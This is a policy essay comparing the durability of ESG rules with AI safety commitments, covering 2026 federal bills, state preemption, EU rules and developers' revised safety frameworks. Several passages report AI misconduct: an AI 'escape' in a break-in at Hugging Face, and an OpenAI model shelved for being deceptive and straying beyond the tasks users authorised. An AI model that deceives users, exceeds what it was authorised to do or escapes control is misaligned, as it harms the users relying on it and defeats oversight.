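AI safety laws start at a disadvantage here because when a test prevents a catastrophe, nobody knows they have benefited. The defenders of such a law would probably have to be organisations with a steady stake in it, such as auditors who earn fees from it, or developers that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to avoid the cost.

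### The clean-energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed in August 2022 with no Republican votes, was close to a deliberate test of policy feedback. It offered tax credits for many technologies, including wind and solar power, electric cars and batteries. Many of the resulting factories went to Republican areas, where land was cheap and permits were quick. E2, a business group that favours clean energy, counted the major projects companies announced in the law's first two years. Republican-held congressional districts had nearly 60% of the projects and about 85% of the investment.

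The theory seemed to be working in March 2025, when 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. Four months later, nearly all of them voted for a budget law that cut the credits. Under that law, the credit for buying an electric car ended in September 2025. To qualify for credits, wind and solar developers had to start building by July 4, 2026, or have their projects running by the end of 2027.

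The beneficiaries had less political influence than one would expect from the amount invested. Many factories were still under construction, so they had few workers who might have voted to protect them. Tax credits are also hard to see, since a worker at a battery plant may not know that one paid for part of the building. Republicans needed money for their own tax cuts, and Trump had campaigned against Biden's climate policy by name.

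But Congress largely kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, carbon capture and large batteries, although it added restrictions on Chinese suppliers. Unlike wind, solar and electric cars, nuclear power had not become a symbol of the Democratic Party, and oil companies use carbon capture. Beneficiaries could protect a credit if they already belonged to the governing party's coalition, which fits Hacker and Pierson's warning better than the original theory.

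The episode is less alarming for AI than it looks, because both the 2022 law and the 2025 cuts passed through budget reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass tax, spending and debt measures by a simple majority, without facing a filibuster. A law requiring developers to test models and report accidents would mostly fall outside reconciliation, so opponents would normally need 60 votes to repeal it. They could still deny the responsible agency the money it needs.

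### An expired law and a lasting one

If a law has an expiry date, opponents can let it lapse without winning a vote. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might steal or blow up industrial chemicals, and in 2006 it authorised what became the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The programme, which the chemical industry supported, required about 3,200 high-risk sites to write security plans, admit federal inspectors and check staff against a terrorist watch list.

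The programme's legal authority was temporary, and Congress had renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to passing it without a full debate and vote. The Senate did not make time for one, and the authority lapsed on July 28. Companies could keep their fences and guards, but inspectors could no longer check them. Two years later, Congress had still not revived the programme.

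A sunset clause of this kind gives opponents the advantage that a law's supporters usually have, because supporters have to win again every few years and an opponent only has to cause a delay. In the chemical case, feedback had worked as predicted and the regulated industry wanted the law to continue, but a single senator and a crowded calendar were enough to prevent its renewal.

The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 has been more durable. It requires the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to fall 85% by 2036. HFCs are refrigerants that can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Trump signed the act in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill, and it has stayed in force under presidents of both parties. Its lead Senate sponsors were John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat.

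Chemical makers such as Honeywell and Chemours had already invested in replacement refrigerants, and they wanted the law because it would create a market for those products. The drafters wrote the year-by-year schedule of cuts into the statute itself, with no expiry date. They also kept the climate out of the law's title, much as ESG's founders chose a neutral name, although in this case the industry's financial interests favored the law.

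The statute has not protected every rule made under it. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to loosen its deadlines for switching certain kinds of equipment to new refrigerants. Congress had let the agency set those deadlines, but it wrote the 85% cut into the statute itself, so the EPA could not change it.

AI developers are only partly like the refrigerant makers. A company with a good testing programme might welcome a law that forces competitors to build one, but it can't sell safety tests as a replacement for its model. A law that leading developers want for commercial reasons also exposes them to the accusation of regulatory capture that David Sacks made against Anthropic.

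### What courts protected in 2026

A president who can't repeal a law may order agencies to stop carrying it out, and then its survival depends on judges. Environmental groups, states and grant recipients won a series of such cases in 2026, which Jones (2026), in *Environmental Rollback Litigation Wins in Court*, summarises:

- On June 26 the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to cancel the 2024 limit on soot in the air.
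- On August 4 the full D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not freeze about $20 billion in clean-energy grants.
- On September 2 a judge temporarily stopped the EPA from reclassifying the waivers that let California set its own vehicle standards.
- On September 22 a judge overturned the EPA's termination of Solar for All, a grant programme for household solar power.

In the soot case, the EPA asked the court to throw out its own limit, much as the SEC had hoped judges would throw out its climate rule. The request failed, and the limit stayed in force. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits that protect public health, whereas no statute requires the SEC to collect emissions figures. An agency has much less freedom to abandon a rule when Congress has specifically ordered it to make one.

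These victories were slow. The August ruling restored an injunction from April 2025, so the grant money had been in dispute for well over a year. The ruling on California's waivers is only preliminary.

Courts offer even less help when an agency neglects to enforce a statute. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If a statute required the Commerce Department to publish testing standards within 180 days, a court could order it to do so, but a lawsuit would probably fail if the department published the standards and then never investigated anyone.

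### European law as a backstop

Supporters of ESG and of AI safety have both hoped that European law would constrain American companies when the US government would not. A multinational that has to report its emissions in the EU might as well report them everywhere.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since 2023, would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2025, before most of them had filed anything, the European Commission proposed to shrink it. The resulting version covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover, which exempts well over four-fifths of the original group. The EU also narrowed a companion law that requires companies to look for environmental and human rights abuses among their suppliers. That law now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion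 in turnover, and it no longer requires climate transition plans.

European companies had complained about the cost, and a conservative majority in the European Parliament sympathized with them. American pressure also played a part. In a trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU agreed to keep both laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. Foreign law is an unreliable substitute for domestic regulation if the domestic government can negotiate to weaken it.

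The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has a more mixed record. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But it did not change the duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 those developers have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

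The European rules that most resemble American frontier-model laws stayed in place, while the ones affecting thousands of ordinary businesses were delayed. One likely reason is that few European companies build such models, so there were fewer local firms to lobby against the rules. That could change if Europe's own AI industry grows or if Washington ties trade terms to the rules. Developers can also keep a model out of Europe, and European law has little power over a model that an American company uses only inside its own offices.

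### Attempts to override state AI laws

American state laws have been a stronger backstop than European laws for both ESG and AI safety. California's emissions law went ahead after the SEC abandoned its rule, and SB 53 took effect without a federal law on frontier models. Whether federal law will preempt state laws is therefore central to how durable these norms are.

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May as part of the budget bill. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the reconciliation rules. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years collapsed shortly before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill and gave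 up in early December.

Trump then signed his order on December 11, 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety.

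An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has passed few statutes that an AI safety law could conflict with. The threat worked better on legislators who had not yet voted. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), the lawyer David Stauss says the administration helped kill AI bills in Utah and Florida, both Republican states.

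### The federal bills of 2026

By mid-2026, Congress had moved from debating whether to have a federal standard to debating how much state law that standard should replace. The table lists the main proposals on frontier models.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main provisions | Effect on state laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, a permanent CAISI | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June |
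| FRONTIER Act | The same six: three Republicans, three Democrats | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | Overrides developer duties in three areas | In House committees since July |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | A duty to design against catastrophe; power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws, extent unclear | Under negotiation in September, no published text |
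| Anthropic's draft | The company; no sponsor in Congress | Government may act only against imminent catastrophic risks | Overrides some state laws | Leaked in October |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D) and Maloy (R) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, emergency powers | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Outline, November |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". The draft would have made the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 national rules, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

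Several features would have made the law hard to neglect. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the law would have established CAISI in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with its current $15 million. Large developers would have had to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess their precautions. State attorneys general could have enforced the rules alongside the Justice Department, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

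In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models. The draft would have cancelled California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court, and part of a law on watermarking. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI and their general laws on matters such as product liability, civil rights and privacy. The three-year limit applied only to the preemption, so states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing. Under the chemical programme's sunset clause, by contrast, the regulation itself lapsed when Congress did not act.

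The limit did not satisfy the critics. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps run Public First, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

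On July 23, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's provisions on frontier models. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public the same week. In a statement released by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republicans, gave such an escape as her reason for supporting the bill.

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the narrower preemption would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, outside auditing or the reporting of catastrophic incidents. States could still pass laws on how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set conditions on their own purchases. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would lapse after about 45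 days, and a final one would last up to 90 days but could be renewed.

The change won over several critics. Bullock, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI, a research group on AI auditing, also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Under the bill, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. If preemption began at once and officials then missed their deadline, developers might have weaker duties than before the law passed.

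The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would constrain a hostile administration in some ways but not others. The responsible official "shall" issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so a court could probably enforce those duties. Developers would have to publish and follow a framework, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. But the official could raise, though not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The bill does require the thresholds to fit the actual danger, which would give a court a standard to check them against.

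Its safety standard is also loose. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an AI enthusiast could reach that conclusion about almost any model. A new under secretary for AI security, chosen by the commerce secretary, would apply the standard.

On the other hand, the bill would create groups with a reason to defend it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need assessments from licensed verifiers. The verifiers would make money from the law, as accountants do from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and they might defend their fees more vigorously than their standards. To prevent this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approves turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer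 failed to fix it.

In September, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a draft Senate AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Drawing on Reuters reporting, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a release, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests.

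On September 16 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories of the letter, published by Carson's organisation, ARI (2026), ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, a political range that ESG's defenders never had.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the bill would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics objected that it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Even a developer known for supporting safety rules may want tight limits on what the government can do to its models, which is a reason not to rely on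 developers as the main defenders of AI safety laws.

Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published their outline of the SAFE AI Act two weeks after the midterms. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. Utah is one of the states where the White House had helped to stop a bill. The outline combines emergency powers with full freedom for the states, which earlier bipartisan bills had not offered. Its sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text.

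Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that fifty different audit rules would waste safety staff's time and that a national standard would reach developers in states that would never regulate them. The strongest argument against preemption comes from ESG's history. If federal law had barred states from requiring emissions reports, the SEC's retreat would have ended mandatory reporting nationwide. Joint enforcement by state attorneys general would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the attorneys general could enforce only the rules that federal officials had kept.

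### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to a report published the next day (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Their victory does not guarantee that any of the bills in the table will pass. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will expire with the current session, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

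The immediate change is that Thune and Cruz will lose the power to decide what the Senate and its Commerce Committee vote on. Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which could reveal information about the unpublished testing framework. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead the House committee that has the FRONTIER Act, told reporters he wants to "rein in Big Tech".

Numbers still limit what the new majority can do. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated on the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On that count:

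- To beat a filibuster, they would need 60 senators, so at least 4 Republicans.
- To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. That means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also stresses the president's veto. Hashim nevertheless expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim assumes Trump will sign it, since the midterm defeat may have discredited his advisers and AI companies may soften their opposition. That is possible, but Trump has so far preferred voluntary schemes, even when AI incidents were in the news.

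Democrats also disagree about what voters asked for. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the midterms were a vote for guardrails and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Within the party, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to restrict superintelligence and halt new data centres, while Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact".

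Trump's veto power might make a federal AI law more durable, if one passes. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act alone, and Republicans felt no obligation to keep it. Any AI law before 2029 will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so Republicans would find it harder to campaign against it as a Democratic project. A later Congress would also need 60 senators to repeal it, unless the majority abolished the filibuster.

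The bargain will most likely be over preemption of state laws. Democrats don't need to offer as much of it as Trahan did in June, and the SAFE AI Act includes none. But they also gained governors, attorneys general and state legislative chambers, so stalled state AI bills may now get another chance. The more laws the states pass, the more developers will want a single national standard, and the more they may accept in exchange for one.

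## What companies kept and dropped when the politics changed

American law never required most of what companies did in the name of ESG, just as it doesn't require an AI developer to stop work on a model it can't yet make safe. Companies chose these ESG practices and could drop them at any time. So what they did after the politics changed, as distinct from what they said, is good evidence of which practices they wanted for their own reasons.

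### ESG in words and in reports

Many companies quickly stopped using the term ESG. FactSet, a financial data company, searched the quarterly earnings calls of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It found that 155 of them mentioned ESG in the last quarter of 2021, but only 61 did in the second quarter of 2023. Roe cites Financial Times reports from March 2025 that multinationals were also removing mentions of climate change from their websites and of diversity programmes from their annual reports.

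Climate targets changed much less. The accounting firm PwC studied nearly 7,000 companies that had reported in 2024 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects emissions data. It found that 84% were keeping or raising their climate ambitions and 16% were lowering them. The sample leaves out any company that had stopped reporting, and the reports predate Trump's second term, so the figures may overstate companies' commitment. But most of the large American banks also kept internal targets after leaving their climate alliance.

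A company loses almost nothing by avoiding a word that hostile politicians could easily find in its earnings calls. But emissions figures have other users, including European regulators, big customers that need their suppliers' numbers and, since November 2026, the state of California.

### BlackRock's votes on environmental and social proposals

Votes are a better measure than public statements of what a company kept or dropped, and BlackRock publishes its votes. The table shows how often it supported environmental and social shareholder proposals, such as requests to disclose emissions. The figures for the first three years come from NTD, those for 2024 from Jessop of Reuters, those for 2025 from ESG Dive, and the latest from BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026).

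| Year ending in June | Proposals BlackRock voted on | Share it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 172 | 47% |
| 2022 | 321 | 22% |
| 2023 | 399 | 7% |
| 2024 | 493 | 4% |
| 2025 | 358 | 2% (7 proposals) |
| 2026 | 318 | 0.3% (1 proposal) |

The counts are not perfectly comparable, because BlackRock later revised the 2023 total to 455 and included Japan in its count for the first time in 2026. Neither change could account for a fall of this size.

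BlackRock supported only one proposal in the latest year. It asked NVR, an American homebuilder, to disclose its greenhouse gas emissions. NVR had already told investors that climate rules and extreme weather could raise its costs, according to BlackRock's *By the numbers* (2026).

BlackRock still supports some shareholder proposals. It voted for about 11% of all shareholder proposals in the year to June 2025, according to its *2025 Global Voting Spotlight* (2025), and about 9% the year after. Most of those it now supports concern governance, such as the voting rights of small shareholders.

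BlackRock also continued some of its climate work. In the year to June 2026, it held 706 company meetings that covered climate or natural resources. That spring, it voted against directors or withheld votes from them at three companies over poor climate disclosure. It identifies the companies as a Saudi cement maker, a Philippine bank and a Philippine conglomerate. Apart from the NVR vote, BlackRock opposed management over climate risk at companies outside the United States.

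BlackRock now also votes $208 billion of shares under separate climate guidelines, on behalf of funds and accounts with explicit climate goals. That is just over 2% of the money in its index-based share funds and accounts. Climate-based voting survived where clients had asked for it, which largely answers Vivek Ramaswamy's complaint that clients hadn't consented.

### Whether politics or returns drove the retreat

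Investors also had financial reasons to lose interest in ESG. During the oil boom of 2022, energy shares in the S&P 500 returned more than 60%, while the index as a whole lost about 18%. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which hurt wind and solar developers because they borrow heavily at the start of a project. Oil companies had little reason to fear a Texas blacklist designed to protect them, but BP still reduced its planned cut in oil and gas output by 2030 from 40% to 25% in February 2023, and Shell weakened a climate target the following year.

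Returns and interest rates explain much of where investors put their money, but they explain BlackRock's votes less well, because voting for emissions disclosure costs no more when rates are high.

BlackRock's own explanation is that the proposals got worse. In 2021 the SEC widened the range of proposals that companies had to put to a vote, and the number roughly doubled. BlackRock told investors in 2024 that most were over-reaching, lacked economic merit or were unlikely to help shareholders in the long run. Opponents of ESG were also filing more proposals of their own, which rose from 3% of the total in 2020 to 16% in 2024. Other shareholders also became less supportive, and median support for environmental and social proposals at American companies fell from 13% in the year to June 2024 to 6.7% two years later.

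Roe accepts part of this, but points out that support among all shareholders roughly halved between 2021 and 2024, while support from BlackRock, which politicians had singled out more than any other investor, fell by about 90%. Roe also notes that shareholder activism on climate grew during Trump's first term and shrank during Biden's, so control of the White House can't explain these changes, and the pressure came from state officials and the oil industry.

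The timing supports a mixed explanation. BlackRock's support had already dropped from 47% to 22% by June 2022, two months before Texas listed the firm as a boycotter, so weaker proposals may account for much of that first fall. They are a much less convincing explanation for why BlackRock later supported only one proposal out of 318.

### Why ESG had few defenders inside companies

Roe thinks advocates of corporate social responsibility chose the wrong ally. They joined with large shareholders, above all BlackRock, to pressure executives. But BlackRock needed to keep pension funds in oil-producing states as clients, and it backed away when some of them withdrew their money. Larry Fink wrote in his 2023 letter that it was not asset managers' role to be "the environmental police".

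Executives might have been stronger partners. Many of them want more freedom from shareholders who care only about profit, and social aims give them a respectable reason to ask for it. When American executives and shareholders have fought over legislation, the executives have usually won.

That alliance has a poor record, however. In the 1980s, executives threatened by hostile takeovers persuaded many states to let them consider employees and other groups when resisting a bid. Once they had fended off the bidders, they did little for those employees. Roe therefore thinks advocates would need binding terms. Even then, Roe doubts that society would gain, because executives with more freedom might run their companies badly.

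AI safety started with executive support that ESG lacked, because executives at the leading developers made the promises themselves. Some also limited their investors' power. Anthropic's board, for example, must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, before changing the company's safety policy. But executives who don't need shareholders' approval to make a promise can also withdraw it without asking anyone outside the company.

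### How companies kept their 2023 White House promises

The most thorough study of voluntary AI promises covers the period before Trump returned to office. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point only if a company's own published material showed it had met the item by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

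The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

The results for particular promises say more about motive:

- All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is also how they sell them.
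- Fifteen listed uses that they considered inappropriate.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information about risks with the government.
- Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources.
- Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a model's learned abilities, and 11 of them scored zero.

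A company that published no adequate evidence scored zero, even if it had done the work. Developers have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories hardly develop models. The study also can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because some may have planned the same work anyway.

Even so, the gaps can't be a reaction to Trump, because companies were already neglecting the less convenient promises, or at least not showing that they kept them, while the president who had asked for them was still in office. Wang and colleagues blame both vague wording and the lack of checks.

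### Anthropic's decision on pausing

In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained it.

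On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

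In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. **Tests had proved less conclusive than it expected.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before they ended.
2. **The political climate was "anti-regulatory".** Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time models became this capable.
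3. **One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.** The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Competition is the most direct explanation for why Anthropic gave up the pause. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Politics mattered because it removed the expected solution, a law that would bind every developer. No official is known to have demanded that Anthropic give up the pause, whereas Texas had told BlackRock fairly precisely what it wanted. Pete Hegseth's ultimatum to the company probably didn't prompt the new policy, since the two came on the same day and a rewrite of this kind takes much longer than a day.

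Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain or improve the filters it had used since May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. It dropped the promise that would have burdened it most, before any model had triggered it.

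The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic says in its defence that it had always called the policy a living document and that it changed the terms openly. This defence has some merit, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it whenever it is about to apply.

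The criticism grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The accelerationists presumably signed for reasons other than wanting a stricter pause.

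Republicans had punished BlackRock for keeping ESG commitments, while these critics wanted Anthropic to face consequences for abandoning a safety commitment. Such criticism could make other developers more reluctant to weaken their policies. It could also lead them to promise less, since companies that never offered an unconditional pause have been criticized less for not having one.

### What the frameworks allow if a rival goes ahead

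Publishing a safety framework has become common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published one before the 2026 revisions. But the three best-known frameworks all make some protections depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as its foundation. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made adoption of its protocols partly dependent on the rest of the field. The table compares those versions with the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

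| Developer and version | If a competitor proceeds without similar safeguards | Limits on the developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It "may adjust" its requirements | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It makes no promise to delay | It keeps the protections it planned regardless of others, and remains free to pause |
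| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | It decides for itself |

Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Its working definition of "highly capable" is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. It gives up relatively little by delaying in either case, because it either has a lead or is catching up with rivals that are also being careful. It makes no such promise for when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is the case that worried people in 2023.

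OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper because it requires the company to remain safer than the competitor it is responding to. But staying slightly safer than a careless competitor is a low standard, and OpenAI decides whether it has met it. Google DeepMind also judges its own compliance. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) strengthened security requirements, but the newsletter frontierrisk concludes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

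With all three clauses in place, one careless developer could lead the others to lower their protections, much as each bank's exit from the climate alliance made the next exit easier. Unlike the banks, the developers would not have to resign from anything to do so.

State and European laws now set minimum requirements for some of these practices. Anthropic keeps a separate document on how it complies with such laws, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May. OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping separate documents makes it clearer which promises the law requires, but it also lets a developer weaken its voluntary promises without changing its compliance document.

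### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

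OpenAI had a competitive reason to release the model, so its decision to hold it back is better evidence of a working norm than any published framework. But politics, for once, gave it a reason to be cautious. The break-in at Hugging Face was recent news and OpenAI was about to sign the White House safety accord, so another incident would have been very damaging.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, because few businesses want to give their files and passwords to an agent that deceives them or ignores its instructions. And the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that serves paying customers well and is dangerous mainly to other people.

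### Practices that serve a company's own interest

Companies mostly kept practices that people other than safety or climate advocates wanted. The outlook in the table is a judgment based on the evidence above and assumes no new law.

| Practice | Company's own reason to continue | What companies did | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring emissions | Customers, investors and foreign regulators ask for the data | Most of those reporting in 2024 kept their targets | Good |
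| Describing a model's abilities | It helps to sell the model | All 16 companies did it | Good |
| Testing whether a model follows instructions | Customers need reliable products | OpenAI shelved a model that fell short | Good, though results may stay private |
| Protecting model weights | Theft helps competitors | 11 of 16 companies published no adequate evidence | Fair, but hard for outsiders to check |
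| Blocking help with biological weapons | It avoids disaster and blame, at a moderate cost | Anthropic kept its filters | Fair |
| Sharing private risk information with the government | Goodwill and expert help | 2 of 16 companies had arrangements by the end of 2024 | Depends on who is in office |
| Voting for environmental and social proposals | Little, unless clients ask | BlackRock supported 1 of 318 | Poor |
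| Pausing while competitors continue | Almost none | Anthropic withdrew its promise | Poor |

A company's self-interest best protects people who can take their business elsewhere. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will complain and may switch to a competitor. Someone harmed by a weapon that a stranger built with a model's help was probably never a customer, just as most people harmed by a power station's emissions don't own shares in it. Both ESG and AI safety norms exist largely to protect such people, and companies acting alone have the least reason to keep up the practices that would protect them most.

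## How to design AI safety commitments that survive a change of government

Companies left to themselves tend to neglect practices that mainly protect strangers, so those practices need outside support. Some kinds of support are much more likely than others to outlast the officials who created them.

Testing before release is a useful example because American politicians and companies have already tried or proposed it in nearly every legal form. Suppose a rule gives an outside team 30 days to test each new frontier model before its developer releases it. The team tests whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or act against its instructions. The developer then publishes the test dates and scores.

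### One testing rule in five legal forms

| Form | What it would say | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | "We will give outside testers 30 days with every new frontier model." | Management rewrites the policy, or allows ten days and doesn't mention it |
| Executive order | Agencies must offer a 30-day test to any developer that wants one | A president signs a new order, or an agency leaves the testing team without staff |
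| Contract term | The government will buy a model only if an approved tester has had it for 30 days | An agency head drops the term from new contracts or waives it |
| State law | Nobody may release a frontier model in the state without the test | Legislators repeal or soften it, a judge blocks it, or Congress preempts it |
| Federal law | Nobody may release a frontier model in the United States without the test | Congress repeals it or withholds the money, a judge strikes it down, or officials don't enforce it |

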